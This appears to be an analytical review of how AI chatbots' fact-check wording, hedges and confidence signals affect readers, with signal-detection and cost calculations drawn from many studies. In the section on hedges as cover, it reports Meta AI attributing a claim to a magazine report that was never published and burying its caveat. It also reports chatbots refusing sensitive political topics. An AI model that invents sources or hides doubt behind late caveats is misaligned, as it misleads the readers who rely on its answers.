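Matching works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Models' unprompted hedges are a poor guide to which answers to doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so the hedges were somewhat informative. But a reader who distrusted only hedged answers would have accepted about three-quarters of the errors. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

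Models' internal confidence signals do better, but they still leave many confident errors. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published AUC values for these signals on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to get its error rate down to 5%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that newer models aren't always better calibrated than older ones.

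Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why a model's text conveys so little of its internal confidence. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people like long, detailed explanations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly cites evidence that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. The other guess is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

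*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in nearly every test, models' stated confidence better predicted whether they would answer or abstain than whether they were right. Their token probabilities showed little or no such difference. When a model says "I'm sure", it may therefore mean mainly that the model has settled on an answer.

### More discerning, or only more cautious?

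A hedge could help people reject wrong answers in particular, or it could make them reject more answers of every kind. The hedges in the medical experiment were random, so people couldn't have used them to tell which answers to reject, even though they followed fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones, which seems to show the first effect.

Percentage points can mislead here, because a figure near 100% has less room to move than one near 50%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate perception from caution, deals with this by putting both figures on a common scale:

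*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers followed) − *z*(share of wrong answers followed)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people only become more cautious, both terms fall by the same amount and *d*′ doesn't change, but *d*′ rises if they get better at telling right from wrong.

The table applies this to the individual answers in the medical experiment and to a newer study of a puzzle task. The *d*′ values are rough because they come from group averages.

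| Wording | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first-person group: no hedge | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.31 |
| Medical, first-person group: hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Medical, impersonal group: no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Medical, impersonal group: hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |
| Puzzle: no hedges | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Puzzle: hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
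| Puzzle: hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |

In the medical experiment, a hedge on a particular answer made people more cautious about that answer but no better at judging it. Yet the group that saw first-person hedges judged answers better overall than the group that saw no hedges (*d*′ of 1.24 compared with 0.76), and was better even on the unhedged answers. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" a few times made people check everything more carefully. They reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The evidence that they checked more overall is weaker, because the groups did not differ significantly in searching or link use.

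The puzzle study is a better test of whether it matters where the hedges go. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves in which an AI had followed someone's instructions to place a puzzle piece. In the three versions in the table, participants couldn't see the board, but the AI described the piece it had chosen. One version added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which was possible only because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. Another added the same hedges wherever the model had reported high uncertainty.

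Well-placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and of right moves by only 5. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty cut acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by 18. People thought the AI sounded about equally confident in both versions (59 and 57 out of 100, compared with 86 without hedges). On these moves, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors, so the hedges based on it were close to random. Each version had only 42 people, so the larger drop in acceptance of right moves may be partly due to chance.

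Adding a description of the piece helped people reject wrong moves, even without a hedge. When people saw only the AI's original, often vague message, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones. When they also saw the description, they accepted 57% of wrong moves and still 79% of right ones, because they could compare the description with the instruction.

Signs of uncertainty can also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted the medical experiment for 192 people, using answers from GPT-4o mini and uncertainty scores instead of hedges. None of the three ways of showing the scores improved accuracy. When each reasoning step had its own score, people clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% when there were no scores. They also searched the web less. The scores may have made them feel that the answers had already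 been checked.

A hedge might help people specifically reject wrong verdicts in two ways. It can carry information, if it appears mostly on wrong verdicts, or it can prompt people to check. An experiment could separate these effects from general caution about all verdicts by comparing four versions of a fact-checker, with hedges on no verdicts, on all of them, on a random half, or only where the model's internal confidence is low. Only half of the people in each group would be able to search the web.

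If hedges only make people cautious, *d*′ should be about the same in all four versions. If they work by carrying information, *d*′ should rise only in the matched version, even for people who can't search. If they work by prompting people to check, random hedges should raise *d*′ too, but only for people who can search.

A better experiment would show some participants a right verdict on each claim and others a wrong one. In the medical experiment, the AI's wrong answers were always on the same four questions, so any difference in how participants responded to right and wrong answers could have come from the questions themselves. The AI should also be right more than half the time. At 50% accuracy, rejecting an equal share of right and wrong answers does no harm overall, so an experiment can easily miss the harm that the same caution would do to users of a more accurate checker.

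## Which wording would reduce harm

The best wording depends on how often a chatbot is right and whether it can distinguish its weak verdicts from its strong ones. In recent tests, chatbots judged about 98% of mostly settled claims correctly but debunked only about three-quarters of new propaganda stories. A simple calculation suggests using plain wording for verdicts that are probably right and giving no verdict when it would probably be wrong. The case for withholding verdicts is uncertain, though, because people also react to being told a claim is undecided.

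### How often current chatbots are right

In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history, geography and medicine. The model judged 96.8% of them correctly from memory and 97.9% with web search. Most claims of this kind have had well-documented answers for years.

Recent political falsehoods are harder for chatbots to debunk. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each story. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Because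 every story was false, a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the test can't show how often chatbots reject true stories.

Much lower scores come from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, but they describe 15 models released between mid-2024 and March 2025. The models had to match the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims, on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For each rating, the researchers calculated an F1 score from precision (*P*, the share of the model's uses of that rating that were right) and recall (*R*, the share of claims with that rating that the model found):

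F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Without web search, standard models had an average score of only about 0.1 to 0.3 across the six ratings. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models. These scores exaggerate how often a reader would be misled, because rating a "Mostly False" claim "False" counts as an error.

When the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the right summary was among the six retrieved. The models mainly had to find a published answer and repeat it, so the 0.90 is weak evidence of how well they would judge claims that nobody has checked.

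Accuracy also varies with how and where people ask. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news that found large differences between regions and much worse performance when questions were imperfect.

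Some errors come from old or incomplete information. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the charity's 2026 chatbot benchmark. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Journalists who assessed over 3,000 answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* found major accuracy problems, including outdated facts, in a fifth of them.

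### How well chatbots signal doubt

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state a probability with each answer. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The researchers had the models predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the chance that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, so the difficulty varied while the task stayed the same. The researchers then compared these stated chances with official life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by enough. If fact-checks follow the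 same pattern, stated confidence is least reliable on the hardest claims, where readers most need a warning.

Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models name the author of a text and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were right more often than their stated confidence implied. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. Naming authors is not fact-checking, but a reader who switches between chatbots can't assume that "80% sure" means the same thing in each.

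*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that models' accuracy fell by 3.5 points outside English, while their confidence fell by only 1.8 points. When models answered only above the confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English, their answers in other languages were 92.5% accurate.

Fact-checking usually needs web search, which may make overconfidence worse. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), search made AI agents more overconfident, while tools for running code made them less so. Running code gives a definite result that can expose an error, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and a model may mistake related text for supporting evidence.

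### Four wording policies

Suppose a verdict is right with probability *p* and moves readers *s* points toward whatever it says. Right verdicts move them toward the truth and wrong ones move them away, so the average movement toward the truth is:

*s* × *p* − *s* × (1 − *p*) = *s* × (2*p* − 1)

The tone experiment by Wu and colleagues gives two values of *s*, 15.6 points for plain wording and 10.6 for hedged wording. If the checker assesses 100 claims and is right on 95% of the 80 well-supported ones and 40% of the 20 weak ones, it is right on 84% overall.

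| Policy | Movement toward the truth | Movement away from it | Average gain per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording for all 100 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| Hedges for all 100 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Hedges for the weak 20 only | 12.7 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| No verdict for the weak 20 | 11.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |

(The figures are rounded separately.)

Hedging everything is clearly the worst policy, because it weakens 84 right verdicts to soften 16 wrong ones. The other three policies have similar average gains but differ a good deal in harm. Withholding the weak verdicts removes three-quarters of the shift in beliefs away from the truth.

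In this model, hedging the weak verdicts can never be the best choice. If a verdict is more likely right than wrong, plain wording gains more, and if it is more likely wrong, saying nothing loses less. Hedges have a place only if the aim is for readers to believe a claim as strongly as the evidence warrants. The Brier score captures this aim. If a verdict is right with probability *p* and a reader ends up believing it with probability *q*, the reader's average score is:

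*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The best wording is therefore the one that brings *q* closest to *p*. A reader who starts at 50% and shifts by the average amount ends up at 65.6% after plain wording and 60.6% after a hedge. For this reader, plain wording is best when the verdict has more than a 63% chance of being right, a hedge is best between 55% and 63%, and no verdict is best between 50% and 55%. When the verdict is 95% reliable, even plain wording leaves this reader far less confident than they should be.

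### Assumptions that change the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | All plain | Weak 20 hedged | Weak 20 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| Weak verdicts are right 60% of the time | 11.9 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Wrong verdicts move people half as far as right ones | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Movement away from the truth counts three times | 5.6 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
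| Only half of the 20 claims treated as weak really are | 10.6 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| "Unverifiable" moves people as in He and colleagues' study 1 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| "Unverifiable" moves people as in their study 2 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

This result depends largely on the weak verdicts being only 40% accurate. If these true/false verdicts were known to be right only 40% of the time, reversing them would make them right 60% of the time. At 60% accuracy, using plain wording for every verdict works better.

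In the Wikipedia experiment by Si and colleagues, wrong verdicts moved people only about half as far as right ones. If that holds in general, softening wrong verdicts would help less than if both kinds were equally persuasive.

The most doubtful assumption is that withholding a verdict doesn't change what people believe, since inconclusive verdicts did move people in earlier experiments. The last two rows convert He and colleagues' results to a 100-point scale, using the estimated numbers of ratings. Inconclusive verdicts moved people an average of about 6 points away from the truth in study 1, because most of the headlines concerned were true, and about 8 points toward it in study 2. Withholding therefore ranks worst using the first result and best using the second, although both studies measured trust, which isn't quite the same as belief, and each figure is based on only a handful of headlines.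 Withholding loses its advantage over hedging if it moves people just 2.1 points away from the truth.

The calculation also assumes that a hedge on one claim has no effect on the others. In the medical experiment, people who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers also followed fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge, so selective hedging may help more than the table suggests. The shift figures combine facts and opinions, and were measured minutes after people read the answer.

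How heavily to weigh harm is a value judgment, and it affects the result more than most of the factual assumptions do. If moving a belief one point away from the truth counts *w* times as much as moving it one point toward the truth, a verdict is worth giving only when *p* is above *w* / (1 + *w*), which is 75% when *w* = 3. A false answer about a medicine or a polling place could justify a high *w*, but one about a celebrity rumour probably doesn't.

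### How a system can estimate its own confidence

Any selective policy needs an accurate way to identify weak verdicts, because hedging a strong verdict loses 4.5 points by the figures above, while hedging a weak one saves only 1.0. Hedging therefore helps overall only if at least 82% of the hedged verdicts are weak. The same threshold applies to withholding verdicts.

One method uses token probabilities, such as the probability the model gives to "False" rather than "True". Longer answers need a score for the whole text, such as perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the words lower probabilities. Such scores don't run from 0 to 1, so *Truth in Contrast* (2026) rescaled them in tests of factual claims by subtracting the lowest score in the set and dividing by the range. A raw score of 4 becomes 0.5 if the set runs from 2 to 6, but 0.25 if it runs from 2 to 10. The results barely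 changed when the researchers took the range from a fifth of the claims and applied it to the rest, but new claims on a social network may not resemble old ones.

Token probabilities have other problems. Many commercial models don't provide them, and according to work cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, training on human feedback can distort them. They also mix doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing, and a falsehood can get a high probability because it appeared many times in the training data.

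Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without access to its internals. The system asks the same question, say, ten times, and if seven answers are "False", its confidence is 70%. This would have caught the problem with Grok's answers about the fake airport video, which contradicted each other within minutes. It would probably have missed many of the chatbot errors in He and colleagues' study, because those chatbots were highly consistent about each headline. Agreement among ten answers also means little if they all rely on the same bad source. Asking ten times costs about ten times as much as asking once.

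The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every small model and test, however accurate the model was. Larger models looked better calibrated only because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to the confidence they stated. Better instructions can help. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether texts were faithful to their sources, and found that calibration improved when prompts defined levels of confidence, such as 95–100 for "absolutely certain". One version also told the model to look for reasons it might be wrong before giving a high score.

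Developers can correct any of these estimates with claims whose answers they know. In temperature scaling, they convert a probability to log-odds, divide by a number *T*, and convert it back:

adjusted log-odds = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*

A *T* above 1 pulls confidence toward 50%, but the right *T* depends on the questions. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the best *T* was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions built around popular misconceptions. If these values applied to a true/false verdict, a stated 95% would stay at 95% with the first and drop to 58% with the second. A correction based on easy facts could therefore leave a checker badly overconfident about rumours.

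Even with a fairly good confidence signal, a checker should withhold few verdicts. Suppose it is right 84% of the time and its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.8, which is typical of published results for models' internal signals. Suppose also that the confidence scores of right and wrong verdicts form two bell curves of equal width. Only about 5% of verdicts would be more likely wrong than right, and withholding them would raise the average gain from 10.6 to 10.8 points. If harm counts three times as much as benefit, the checker should withhold about 21% of its verdicts, which would remove 55% of the wrong ones and 14% of the right ones.

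Yang's test shows that withholding a verdict can achieve little when a checker is already accurate. A version of GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain" did so for six of the 95 claims, three true and three false, and got two of the remaining 89 wrong. The version that used ordinary web search and had to give a verdict on every claim also made two mistakes, so it must have judged at least four of those six claims correctly.

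### Labels, percentages and reasons

For a well-supported verdict, the evidence favours a plain opening such as "This is false" followed by the fact that settles it. Adding "undoubtedly" does not help, since emphatic answers were no more persuasive than plain ones, and it may make a mistake look worse if the reader discovers it.

Readers learn what a checker concluded from the label "rated false", but "disputed" means only that somebody disagrees, which is true of most political claims. In the closest test, a rumour experiment by Park and colleagues, "Mostly False" lowered belief and "Divided Evidence" had no clear effect. Pennycook and colleagues tested "Disputed" and "FALSE" in separate experiments, one on perceived accuracy and the other on sharing, so their results don't allow a direct comparison. Still, "disputed" is a poor choice for a claim that the evidence clearly refutes. It is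 also a poor choice for one nobody has investigated, because it implies there are two sides to weigh.

"Likely false" is a middle option between a flat verdict and no verdict, and it can do less harm than a flat "false" even when people misread it. Readers commonly take "likely" to mean anything from 55% to 85%. If a verdict has a 72% chance of being right, then by the formula above, reading "likely" as 55% adds 0.029 to a person's average Brier score, and reading it as 85% adds 0.017. Reading a flat "false" as 99% certain adds 0.073.

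Adding a number should help readers interpret a fact-check more consistently, if it is clear what the number refers to. "About a 70% chance that this claim is false" is clearer than "False, 70% certainty". The number also has to come from a calibrated estimate, because otherwise it only makes a guess look precise.

*More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 537 people in which an AI credibility system rated social media posts either as simply true or false or with a probability. The probabilities led to more nuanced opinions and made people more willing to use such a system. That is encouraging for claims that are really in doubt, but a more nuanced opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, someone who becomes only 70% sure of a well-documented fact is less sure than the evidence justifies.

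A hedge that names the reason for doubt should be more useful than "I'm not sure", because it gives the reader something to check. "The only source is an anonymous account" and "Two official counts disagree" call for different responses. The evidence for this is indirect. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, a description of the chosen piece helped people reject wrong moves, whether or not the AI hedged. But explanations of uncertainty made no significant difference in the experiment with the windmill claim, where some of the reasons were little more than similar wording, so a bad reason may be no better than a vague hedge.

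Adding a date is an easy way to give such a reason. Chatbots that presented old policies as current could have written "According to guidance from March 2025", and readers would have known to look for a newer version. During breaking news, a chatbot could write "As of 3 p.m. on Tuesday, no news outlet has confirmed where this video was filmed". Readers would then know why there is no verdict and when to ask again, and that the missing confirmation isn't evidence that the video is fake. None of these experiments varied the date on a verdict, so the benefit is a reasonable guess. Chatbots can also get the date of the content wrong. According to Full Fact, Grok said that police video of a "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London showed an anti-lockdown protest in 2020.

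Geographical limits work the same way. If a rule applies only in England, the accurate answer is "True in England, false in Scotland", with no hedge. "This is probably true" would be less accurate and less helpful.

When the evidence doesn't support a verdict, the chatbot should say what it looked for and what it found. A bare "Unverifiable" leaves readers to guess whether the claim is suspicious or just new. Adding "Many true reports can't be confirmed this early" might keep readers from taking the label as a mild "False", but this wording also needs testing.

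### Hedges as cover for falsehoods

Hedges can let a chatbot repeat a falsehood and still appear careful. NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report that the magazine *Le Point* had never published, and described its supposed contents. It didn't mention that it had found no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, under "Context & caveats". Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but may not be the loophole companies hope for.

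This is a good objection to putting doubt at the end of an answer, but it is weaker against doubt stated in the first sentence, before the claim gets any support. NPR's scoring gives developers the right incentive, because NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a direct and accurate response, analysed the story correctly at some point and reached the right conclusion. NPR labelled answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures, so Meta AI could not earn full credit for a late caveat. Google objected that many of the failed responses contained useful context and links. That may be true, but a hurried reader might never reach them.

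A developer could also hedge every answer to avoid being plainly wrong, but the Brier score, where lower is better, penalises this. On the 100 claims above, a checker that stated 60% confidence in every verdict would score 0.192. One that stated 95% for the strong verdicts and 40% for the weak ones would score 0.086. Even a checker that stated 99% for everything would score 0.157, which is better than hedging every verdict at 60%.

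Withholding verdicts can also leave falsehoods uncorrected. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer on topics that Beijing considers sensitive, which has nothing to do with weak evidence. Western companies have also avoided political topics. In tests for the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024), Google's Gemini often declined questions about the British election that ChatGPT and Perplexity answered. Developers could make such refusals easier to detect by having chatbots distinguish "I found no good evidence" from "I don't answer questions on this topic", and by publishing how often they give each response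 on each subject.

### Readers who ignore hedges

Another objection, which has some truth to it, is that hedges don't work because people skip over them. Hedged answers in the tone experiment still moved people two-thirds as far as plain ones, and stated confidence made little difference in the large experiment by Warren and colleagues. Tang and colleagues also cite research in which people overlooked general warnings because they had grown used to them or had seen too many false alarms.

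But the medical experiment showed that people don't ignore hedges completely. Another reason to hedge rarely is that people learn to skip "I can make mistakes" when a chatbot ends every reply with it, but they might still notice a warning on one answer in ten.

If people ignored every hedge, hedging the weak verdicts would do no more harm than wording them plainly, and the average gain would stay at 10.6 points. But a developer might treat the hedge as a safeguard and release verdicts it should have withheld. For claims where a wrong answer could do serious harm, leaving out the verdict is safer than qualifying it, because a reader may ignore the qualification and follow the verdict.
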